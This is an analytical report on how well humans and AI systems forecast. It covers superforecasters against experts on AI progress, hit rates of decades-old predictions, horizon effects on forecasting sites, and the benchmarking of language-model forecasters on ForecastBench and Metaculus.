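Steinhardt repeated the exercise for 2023 and added his own predictions. The best score on MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best score on MMLU, 86.4%, fell at the 66th. Both are close enough to the middle to suggest that he had a good idea of the pace of progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, and that superforecasters from the prediction platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters had not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports instead that experts underestimated progress more than the forecasters did, so it is less certain which group underestimated progress most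 than that the groups underestimated it.

Forecasts for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, compared a survey's median forecasts with the outcomes in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where the forecast of 62% was 20 points too low. The forecasters easily beat the no-change rule, which would have predicted 24.5% on OSWorld. They had presumably learned from earlier surprises, and people who answer such a survey probably follow AI closely.

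Biology experts had less success with a question about AI in their own field. For a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters when language models would reach abilities that might help someone cause an epidemic. Most expected these abilities to arrive after 2030. One was matching a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and researchers found that an existing model may already have done so. This error concerned the present, so a long horizon can't explain it. The forecasters may have known too little about what current models could do.

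The institute now repeatedly surveys the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025 and is to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. It also reports that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Even a perfect method of choosing which expert to believe could therefore remove only about half of the uncertainty.

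Some of the panel's questions ask what its own members will later think, and predictions on these questions are easy to misread. The institute revised its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after a reader pointed out that it had presented one such prediction about opinion as a prediction about events. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment likewise objected that the institute's summary of a later survey made superforecasters sound more optimistic about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did.

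By the spring of 2026, superforecasters no longer expected AGI later than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, assuming that AGI arrives this century. AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Agreement with experts doesn't show that the superforecasters are accurate, since the institute also judged in 2026, from recent benchmark results, that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

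### Failed transfer or one shared error?

These misses may mean that superforecasters' skill did not carry over to a field that changes quickly. Starting from past events and doubting dramatic claims works well in world politics, but it would mislead them where capabilities and spending grow several-fold within a few years. On all four AI measures, superforecasters gave the outcome less than half the probability that experts did. Hypermind's superforecasters kept underestimating progress after a year of feedback, which is hard to explain as bad luck.

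The other reading is that almost everyone, including the experts, missed the same trend. Better language models raised scores on all four AI outcomes, so the outcomes were not independent. If they had been, the four results together would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If they amount to a single event, the factor is only between two and four. The true factor is probably closer to that lower range, and a difference that small would be unremarkable between two equally skilled groups with different starting assumptions.

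Superforecasters were too optimistic on the climate questions, though less so than the experts, which suggests that they are not simply too conservative about technology. The common problem in the two fields seems to be judging how fast things will change. Both groups correctly predicted the direction of change in AI and hydrogen, but they badly underestimated its speed in AI and overestimated it in hydrogen. Short-run geopolitical questions give little practice at judging speed, because they are mostly about whether something will happen before a deadline.

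If the superforecasters shared a single error, correcting it should make them as accurate as specialists on the next set of AI questions. If their skill doesn't transfer to fast-changing fields, they should fall behind again when some other technology speeds up or AI progress changes pace. The results from Steinhardt's second year fit failed transfer better, but they cover only a few benchmarks, all driven by the same trend. The panel's superforecasters have since revised their AGI dates to match the experts', but this doesn't show that they can anticipate the next surprise.

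For now, the tournament gives some reason to prefer specialists to superforecasters on the speed of AI progress. It gives much less guidance on whose forecasts of AI catastrophe to prefer, because catastrophe also depends on how governments and companies respond and on whether people can regain control. Specialists in machine learning have no obvious advantage in predicting those things, and their accuracy about MATH scores is weak evidence of one.

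## Older long-range predictions and forecasting-platform records

The existential risk tournament won't produce more results until 2030, but researchers can already score predictions that people published decades ago, or use the records of websites where hobbyists have made forecasts since 2008. The choice of questions and the scoring methods explain much of why distant events seem no harder to predict than near ones in several of these collections, and easier in one.

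### Why old predictions are hard to score

People who argue about long-range forecasting usually rely on anecdotes about old predictions that look prescient or that failed. In a 2019 review for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser looked for a proper track record. He found the existing studies hard to learn much from, and he considered scoring old forecasts himself but decided that the results wouldn't be worth the effort.

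Many old predictions are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Another from that year was that there would be "wide access" to a central data store between 1971 and 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. Even precise predictions can be hard to check. A 1980 prediction was that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but the available figures were for other years, and it isn't obvious where one city ends and the next begins.

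Few of the forecasters said how confident they were. Without probabilities, researchers can't calculate a Brier score or check calibration, so they fall back on the hit rate, the share of predictions that came true. A forecaster can get a high hit rate by predicting the obvious. Muehlhauser would have liked to compare the forecasts with a poll of educated people from the same year or an extrapolation of the trend, but such comparisons are rarely available.

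The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises ever went back to check them. Some futurists weren't mainly aiming for accuracy. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), by a co-author of a 1997 book about the year 2025, reports that the project's 18 sponsors insisted on a "best shot" at what would happen, while the project's own goal was to make them think differently about science and technology. An unlikely but instructive scenario serves that goal well, even though it counts as a miss when someone scores the book.

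### Hit rates at 10, 20 and 30 years

Muehlhauser also commissioned a study. The company that carried it out had earlier found that technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones, and Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether this held for other subjects. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including NASA outlooks, United Nations projections and *The Limits to Growth*. The researchers could check 435 of them, of which only 128 were about technology. The rest covered population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment.

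A forecast counted as a success if it missed the actual date of the event by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore had to come true between 1997 and 2003. As a benchmark, Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time if an event could happen at any point in a 59-year span. The last column of the table applies that assumption separately to forecasts of 10, 15 and 25 years.

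| Horizon | Successes | Hit rate | Hit rate from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 10% |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 128 | 33% | 15% |
| More than 20 years | 94 of 260 | 36% | 25% |

Mullins concluded that no horizon was more accurate than another, but similar hit rates are compatible with a steep loss of accuracy because longer-range forecasts had wider windows in which to come true. The window was 15 years for a 25-year forecast and only six years for a 10-year forecast. The 10-year forecasts did more than three times as well as chance, while the longest-range forecasts did less than one and a half times as well. If the typical forecast in the longest-range group looked 30 years ahead, chance alone would give a 31% hit rate, and most of that group's advantage over chance would disappear.

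These figures depend on an assumed benchmark that Muehlhauser didn't find convincing. He also objected that the study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which gives odd results for forecasts of quantities. If a population grows by 1% a year, a forecast that is 10% too high is almost ten years too early, so it fails as a 25-year forecast. If a machine's speed grows by 40% a year, the same 10% error is only about three months, so the forecast counts as a success.

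The study's claim that every forecasting method beat random guessing is also wrong. Forecasts that relied on expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, below the 21% benchmark. Mullins tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, found that none was, and took this to mean that all were better.

Horizon was also confounded with other differences between the documents. One NASA document had a hit rate of 68%, and a 1964 RAND Corporation study had one of 16%. The 10-year group is small enough that its true hit rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 48%. About 40% of the checked forecasts needed at least moderate interpretation. For example, RAND's experts predicted that by 1984 the military would be using a light, rocket-type weapon for individual soldiers. The bazooka dates from 1942, so the researchers suspected that they had misunderstood the prediction. Muehlhauser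 advised against drawing major conclusions from the study, and that caution applies to its hit rates by horizon.

### Scoring the futurists

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which a Kahn biographer quoted by Open Philanthropy called the most important single work in futurology. Albright (2002) grouped the book's list of 100 technology predictions into nine fields and reported that about 80% of those in computers and communication were judged correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field.

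All 100 predictions came from the same book and looked about as far ahead, so differences in authorship or time horizon can't explain this gap. Albright attributes it to steady trends in computing and communication, which were already getting better and cheaper in 1967 and continued to do so. Someone who had judged Kahn and Wiener by their computer predictions alone would have trusted them far too much on other topics. The 80% figure also doesn't show how well simply extending the trends would have worked, which is roughly the method Albright recommends to later forecasters.

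Mullins scored the same book at 12 successes out of 32, or 38%. The two results don't contradict each other, because Mullins's sample included predictions about population and electricity generation, and its successes had to satisfy the 30% rule. But they show how much a futurist's reputation can depend on who does the scoring.

Kott and Perconti (2018) reached the most favourable verdict. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, they assessed 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 and rated their overall accuracy "quite high" by several measures. Muehlhauser says this study and Albright's share many of the problems he describes. Military equipment also takes years to develop and stays in service for decades, so a well-informed author in the 1990s could have seen much of what armies would use in 2020 already in development.

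### Records from PredictionBook and Metaculus

Forecasting websites avoid some of these problems because every forecast has a probability and a date. The pseudonymous researcher niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, used two of them to study how accuracy changes with horizon. PredictionBook, which opened in 2008, lets any user decide how a question turned out, while Metaculus, which opened in 2015, has moderators and stricter rules. The first dataset had about 44,000 individual forecasts from PredictionBook and 48,000 readings of the crowd's forecast on Metaculus. The median time to the outcome was about four months, and the longest was ten years on PredictionBook and less than four years on Metaculus.

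niplav compared all the forecasts with one another, then the average scores of whole questions, then forecasts on the same question. Metaculus later supplied its full data, with 228,872 forecasts on 916 questions. The table shows the correlations between horizon and Brier score, so a positive number means that accuracy falls as people look further ahead.

| Comparison | PredictionBook | Metaculus, first data | Metaculus, full data |
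|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Averages for whole questions | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Forecasts on the same question | Worse further ahead | Worse further ahead | 0.19 on average |

Oddly, PredictionBook questions that ran longer had slightly better scores (middle row). The first Metaculus data seemed to show the same pattern, but a correlation of −0.01 across 557 questions could easily be chance (p = 0.81). In the full data the correlation was slightly positive, again within the range of chance. So only PredictionBook's result needs explaining, and it is small, with Brier scores about 0.008 lower for each additional year a question lasted.

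Charles Dillon repeated the exercise in 2021 with 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts, in an analysis that niplav cites. The last column below is the average score people would have got if their probabilities had been perfectly calibrated. This score is lower when people give probabilities closer to 0 or 100%.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Actual Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
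| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

On Metaculus, Dillon found the ordinary pattern. The crowd scored 0.151 on forecasts less than a year ahead and almost 0.17 on longer ones.

### How accuracy can seem to improve with horizon

The simplest explanation for the PredictionBook result is that people ask easier questions about the distant future. The calibrated score in Dillon's last column supports this. It falls from 0.138 to 0.118 because people gave more extreme probabilities, mostly low ones, on long-range questions. The gap between the actual and calibrated scores stays between 0.022 and 0.024, so nearly all of the improvement came from questions whose answers seemed more obvious when people made their forecasts.

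The mix of forecasters doesn't seem to be the cause, because Dillon found no large difference in who was answering at each horizon. The mix could have mattered, since users who made more than 100 forecasts scored much better than those who made only one (0.153 against 0.245).

PredictionBook's users also overestimated how often events would happen, and this bias grew with the horizon. Dillon fitted a rough correction that turns a forecast of 50% into 45% for events less than a year away and 32% for events more than five years away. The better Brier scores on distant events therefore don't mean that users understood the distant future better. Someone relying on their long-range forecasts would have been misled more often than someone relying on their short-range ones.

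A second effect arises because niplav measured horizon by the date a question resolved, not by its original deadline. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether some event will happen within four years. Each event has a 20% chance, and a forecaster gives all of them 20% on the first day. Twenty of the events happen, after two years on average, and those questions close early with a Brier score of 0.64. The other 80 run until the deadline and score 0.04. Sorting the questions by how long they lasted makes the four-year forecasts look 16 times as accurate as the two-year ones, although the forecaster gave every event the same probability on the same day.

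Unresolved questions distort the data further, as they did in the existential risk tournament. On a young website, many questions about the distant future are still open, and the data mostly includes those that resolved surprisingly fast. A fairer analysis would include only questions whose deadlines have passed and sort them by deadline. PredictionBook records each question's planned and actual resolution dates, so someone could try this.

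Comparing forecasts on the same question removes differences in difficulty and reverses the PredictionBook result. Both patterns can be true at once, as an invented example shows. Ana and Ben each make two forecasts about a close election, which the challenger wins, and two about whether a country will leave a treaty, which it doesn't.

| Question | Days before outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
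|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | 10 | 60% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Election | 100 | 50% | 0.25 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Treaty | 500 | 10% | 0.01 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Treaty | 1,000 | 20% | 0.04 | 30% | 0.09 |

On each question, both people do worse when they forecast from further away. Yet their average score is better on the two long horizons (0.045) than on the two short ones (0.255), because the treaty question was much easier. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. Ana beats Ben on every row, so pooling the questions still ranks them correctly as long as both answer the same ones, even though it misrepresents the effect of horizon.

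The real data show much the same pattern. niplav found that, on questions with at least ten forecasts, Brier scores on both sites got worse by 0.07 to 0.08 for each extra month before the outcome. That rate can't continue for long, since it would push scores above the maximum of 1 after about a year. A reader who subtracted each question's average score before pooling the forecasts also found that accuracy on both sites fell as the time to the outcome increased, though the correlation was very small.

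Comparing forecasts on the same question mostly measures how much useful news arrives before the outcome. We can learn little from it about forecasts for 2050, because none of these forecasts were made much more than ten years ahead. niplav tried to estimate the point at which forecasts become no better than chance. Two curves fitted the full Metaculus data almost equally well, but one put that point at 638 days and the other at 111 days, so neither estimate is much use.

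### Grantmakers who score themselves

Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) make predictions when they investigate a grant, such as whether a project will reach its goals. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed how these had turned out. The organisation reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, of which 1,345 were ready to be scored and 743 had a verdict. The average Brier score was 0.217, which the organisation compares with 0.250 for chance. Comparison with a base-rate forecast would be a harder test. If 32% of the predictions had come true, someone who knew only that figure and assigned it to every prediction would also have scored 0.217.

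Prieto found no clear relationship between accuracy and horizon. One heading in the post is "Longer time horizons don't hurt accuracy", but Prieto limits this claim to the forecasts that staff were choosing to make. Staff may well predict details for next year, such as how many people a charity will hire, and only broad outcomes for later years. About half of the predictions looked no more than two years ahead, and only 13% looked four years ahead or more. Many overdue predictions are scored only when a grant comes up for renewal, so the scored ones may not be typical.

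The charity evaluator GiveWell (2024) has a similar record, with results for 198 of the 660 forecasts about grants that it made between 2021 and 2023. It collected these results in 2023, so they cover at most about three years. Almost all of its longer-range forecasts were among the 462 that did not yet have results.

Open Philanthropy also examined a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, whose 111 questions had horizons from six months to more than six years. It reports that 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Horizon again had no detectable effect on accuracy, with an estimate close to zero and a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.002 in the regressions Coefficient Giving describes. But with only 69 questions, a correlation would have to be about 0.24 or stronger to be distinguishable from chance, and the 42 questions without a clear answer presumably included most of the longest. The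 analysis also scored the crowd's forecast at the moment each question closed, when much of the uncertainty may already have gone.

### The same people on short and long questions

Averages for a whole website or organisation can't show whether the people who do best on short-range questions also do best on long-range ones. That requires records of the same forecasters on both. The closest evidence in Open Philanthropy's 2019 review is a chart from the Good Judgment Project's unpublished report on its fourth year, which compares superforecasters with regular forecasters at different times before the outcome. About 375 days ahead, regular forecasters were roughly at chance on a measure of discrimination, while superforecasters were well above chance and about as good as they were at 125 days.

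Muehlhauser writes that the apparent stability in the chart between 125 and 375 days is compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods. It is also compatible with a sharp drop in the second or third year, because ten years is almost ten times as far as the chart goes. The stability may also be partly due to the unusual questions that stayed open that long, and the chart doesn't show whether the best superforecasters at 125 days were still the best at 375.

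PredictionBook could provide a first test of whether the same people forecast well at both short and long range. It publishes every user's forecasts, but neither niplav nor Dillon ran this test. In Dillon's data, 76 people had made more than 100 forecasts each, together accounting for 68% of the total. If they also made 68% of the forecasts that looked more than five years ahead, they would average about 12 of those each.

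Scores on so few questions contain a lot of luck. If the long-range scores had a reliability of 0.4 and the short-range ones 0.85, even perfect transfer would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.58. Transfer half as strong would produce about 0.29, and a sample of 76 people is usually enough to distinguish the two.

Question difficulty would be harder to deal with. More than 40% of PredictionBook's questions have a forecast from only one person, so there is nobody to compare that person with, and someone who writes her own easy questions will look skilled at any horizon. Metaculus has about 250 forecasts per question in its full data, so it should be better for this test once enough of its long-range questions have reached their deadlines.

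## Language models as forecasters

Little is known about transfer partly because people make few forecasts. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer hundreds of questions in a day, and researchers can put identical questions to dozens of them. By the summer of 2026, the best systems built on these models were about as accurate as superforecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. It is less clear whether that accuracy extends to other subjects and longer horizons, because researchers still have to wait for the outcomes.

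### How a model produces a forecast

In the simplest case, someone gives a language model a question and asks for a probability. Metaculus uses only slightly more elaborate instructions for its own test bots. Each bot receives the question, some background, the rules for resolving it and a summary of recent news. Before answering, it has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome will be if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. Metaculus also tells the bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

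The news summary matters because a model's training data usually ends months before anyone uses the model. Most developers therefore add a search step, known as retrieval, and some write a program that leads the model through a long research process. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the system built by the company Cassi AI. It splits a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and discards irrelevant or outdated results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and gives the final probability.

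Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which a similar system from the company FutureSearch estimated the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system read 16 websites within two minutes and answered 7% after five. Its reasons included that 200 or more viruses cause colds and that people are reluctant to use preventive sprays against a mild illness. The answer looks as well researched as one about next month, but nobody can score it until 2040.

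Averaging several answers also improves accuracy, up to a point. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared bots with ten of its Pro Forecasters, people with strong records on the site, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. The best single bot scored −4.51, while the combined forecasts of the best 2 to 10 bots scored around −2. Adding many weaker bots made the combined forecast worse.

Developers can also train a model on resolved questions. They choose questions whose answers came after the model's original training data ended, score the model's probabilities, and adjust it to make better-scoring answers more likely. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in the Hindustan Times, describes a related method. Startups give a bot a snapshot of old information, change its instructions and rerun the same questions as often as they like, which human forecasters can't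 do because they can't forget the outcomes.

The practice questions have to resolve between the end of the training data and the day of training, so almost all of them have short horizons. A model may then learn habits that work only over short periods. For example, giving extra weight to the status quo is good advice for a three-month deadline but worse advice over 25 years, since nearly a quarter of the borders and secessionist disputes in Tetlock's 1997 survey had changed by the end.

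### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main test that compares models with superforecasters. It issues new questions every two weeks and scores only forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, began with 1,000 questions a round, half of which were pairs of questions joined together. The test now has 500, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

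Half of the questions are market questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, taken from four forecasting sites and prediction markets. The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes from records of armed conflict, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. One example is whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a 30-day period. A market question needs one forecast, while a dataset question can need up to eight, for outcomes 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and one, three, five and ten years ahead.

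Systems that enter at different times answer different questions, so the institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's, so anyone who submits the market price scores zero. If the market price is 70% and the event doesn't happen, the market's error is 0.49. A forecaster who said 60% has an error of 0.36 and an adjusted score of −0.13.

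Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates every forecaster's skill and every question's difficulty together. It can compare two forecasters who answered none of the same questions if other forecasters share questions with both. But it treats each forecaster's advantage as a single number that applies to every question, so it assumes the skill transfer that one would want to test. The item response models that psychologists fitted to tournament data make the same assumption.

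The human comparison comes from a single exercise on 21 July 2024, in which 39 superforecasters answered 200 of the questions, 90 of them market questions. The institute took the median forecast and also surveyed members of the public. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the company Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters had too little time for so many questions and didn't work in teams. About eight people answered each question, compared with the 16 or more that the company normally uses. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the conditions did differ from those in which superforecasters earned their reputation.

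### Parity with superforecasters

In the first round, the best models did only about as well as the median member of the public. By October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that many models had overtaken the public. GPT-4.5, the best of them, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. If the trend continued in a straight line, models would match superforecasters in November 2026. In March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* moved the projected date to May 2027.

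In July 2026, the institute announced that AI systems had probably already reached parity with superforecasters. It found no statistically significant evidence that the leading systems were less accurate (p = 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind). A test like this can miss a real difference when there is little data, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

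The human scores are also two years old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the institute for comparing improving models with these fixed scores. Superforecasters in 2026 can use AI for research, so they may have improved too. The institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, which should give a fairer comparison.

Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Both had seen the market's price from ten days before the forecasts were due, so their scores partly reflect the market's accuracy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of more than 400,000 resolved forecasts, compares entries with that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by repeating the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

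Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction, because others had singled them out beforehand, and gives p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the human benchmark. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it topped the same leaderboard, so its p-value is too low.

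On market questions, the ordinary models that the institute runs without a market price or a search tool averaged 51.5, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. With the price, they scored 68.1, below the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it. The strong results in 2026 therefore come from complete systems with search, several models and often a market price. They are little evidence of how well a plain chatbot can forecast questions that no market covers.

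### Tournaments against people

Since 2024, Metaculus has run a separate series of contests in which the bots can't see the Pro Forecasters' answers. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), which used two quarters of Metaculus questions, found that leading models seemed to beat the site's crowd but were significantly less accurate than its expert forecasters. The table compares the best bots' combined forecast with the Pros', using figures from Metaculus and its earlier review, *AI forecasting in 2026*. A negative score means the Pros did better.

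| Season | Bots' score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The bots showed no clear improvement for four seasons and then almost caught up with the Pros. The last interval is less than half as wide as the one before, despite a similar number of questions, which suggests that bots and Pros now disagree much less on a typical question. The Pros won 64% of the 99 questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros had a higher total score than any bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

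AI has since won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. In the spring of 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September bots took first, second and fifth place in the summer contest, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI took the top two. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. His bot beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

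The Cup gives the most points to those who are closest to the truth for longest, so it rewards constant updating, which is easier for a bot that can check the news at any hour. Its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and they shared a prize of only $5,000. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes such contests as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. But Liang's bot was leading a separate contest among bots at the time, so its win probably wasn't just luck.

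That forecaster credits the bots' success mainly to research. A bot can do in half an hour what would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic or following the Vatican's newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. This advantage should carry over to any subject with plenty of written evidence, but help much less where nobody has recorded anything relevant, as with the first accident involving a new technology.

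Some bots have made money too. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Reporters tend to hear about the traders who got rich, so FutureSearch's 6% gain on $100,000 since June is probably more typical of a good system.

### From one kind of question to another

Different models have often led the two halves of ForecastBench, dataset questions and market questions. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 was the best model on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions. Bastani and colleagues traced GPT-4.5's lead to copying the market prices in its instructions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Its high rank on market questions was therefore almost no evidence of how well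 it would forecast questions without a market.

By July 2026, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list that covers only dataset questions, and the top three were from the company Torchcast. On market questions, only Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above them. AI evidently matches superforecasters more easily on data than on one-off events. Even with that difference in difficulty, the rankings of all the entries on the two types of question could still be strongly correlated.

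Metaculus's results differ by question type. In spring 2026, the bots did worse than the Pros on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0), but better on questions that asked for a number (3.5). These groups contained 63, 9 and 21 questions, and Metaculus warns against giving the differences much weight. A year earlier, the bots did worse than the Pros on all three types.

Contests of this size are too small to rank systems by subject. Metaculus spread its questions over 17 categories, which leaves about six in each for the comparison with the Pros. With scores as variable as they were in spring 2026, even ten questions on a subject would leave a margin of error of about 13 points either way, far larger than the overall gap between bots and Pros. A company choosing a system to forecast drug trials would need a contest made up of questions about drug trials.

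Tests on single subjects have given mixed results. Dominus recounts a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but didn't beat it. The system reportedly relied on services that track market expectations, so it may have added little to them.

The best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year. As with the existential risk tournament, the researchers disagree about whether the underestimates are one shared error or a sign that past frequencies are a worse guide to AI progress than broad theories about how AI improves with scale.

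Asking a model to assume rapid AI progress doesn't seem to fix this. According to the institute's researchers, the model then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what the assumption implies for each.

About a year earlier, the institute had also found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A conditional question asks, for example, how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. This weakness matters to anyone who wants advice, because choosing between policies means comparing what would happen under each. The researchers who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

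### From a week to several months

ForecastBench lists a new system on its main leaderboard only after 50 days. The Forecasting Research Institute said it introduced the delay because it had found that very short-run accuracy "isn't always correlated with actual forecasting ability". This could be because skill doesn't transfer between horizons or because early scores reflect luck. After ten days, a system has scores only for its week-ahead dataset forecasts and a few market questions. After 50 days, it has scores for many more forecasts, including some over longer horizons, so its ranking could change for either reason.

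Good Judgment reports that in March 2026, four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary list, which includes systems after about ten days. By mid-April, as more questions resolved, three of the four had dropped below them. Observers had noticed these systems because they were at the top, so some regression to the mean was likely even if the systems were equally skilled at forecasting a week and a month ahead.

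The institute nevertheless says its analysis shows that early rankings on dataset questions are robust. For market questions, Dominus reports from the same analysis that stability levels off at a correlation of around 0.8 to 0.9, and that after 50 days about 70% of the top quarter of systems stay there. The two figures are consistent, since a correlation in that range would keep roughly 70 to 75% of the top quarter in place. They are also consistent with the fall of the DeepMind systems, because a field that ranges from very weak to very strong models can keep its overall order while the leading models, which differ little, often change places.

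ForecastBench's dataset questions allow a much cleaner test of whether skill transfers across time horizons. Each system forecasts the same quantity a week, a month, three months and a year ahead, so researchers could score systems separately at each horizon and correlate the results. They could use different questions for the short and long horizons so that the scores don't overlap. With dozens of systems and hundreds of questions, luck would affect the results much less than it does in studies of people.

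Such a test can so far cover only horizons of up to one year. The first round of forecasts was made in July 2024. Its three-year forecasts come due in July 2027, its five-year forecasts in 2029 and its ten-year forecasts in 2034, by which time the models that made them will be long obsolete.

The newest systems have a much shorter record. Judging by its name, the Cassi entry that Dominus analyses seems to have made its first forecasts on 10 May 2026. If so, only its 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts had come due when the institute announced parity in July, and its 180-day forecasts do not come due until November. The superforecasters' dataset scores cover about 520 forecasts, roughly what 110 questions at five horizons would give, so they seem to include forecasts made a year ahead. The difficulty adjustment is meant to make the two records comparable, but it assumes that a forecaster's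 advantage is the same at every horizon.

Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, quoted in Hindustan Times, thinks people still have an edge over AI on forecasts spanning several years. Mantic sells AI forecasts, so he has no obvious reason to overstate human ability, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test his claim.

### Backtesting and leaked answers

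Researchers can avoid some of the wait by backtesting, which means asking a model about past events that came after its training data ended. A model whose data stops at the end of 2022 can forecast whether anyone will detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023, and researchers can score the answer at once.

Testing a language model on past events works only if the answers haven't leaked to it. Karger and colleagues point out that the stated end of a model's training data is often an estimate, and that later rounds of training can add newer information. Search tools can also leak answers, because an article published before an event may have been updated after it. The choice of questions can give answers away too. If someone writes questions from today's headlines and gives them to a model from last year, a question about an obscure mine suggests that something happened there.

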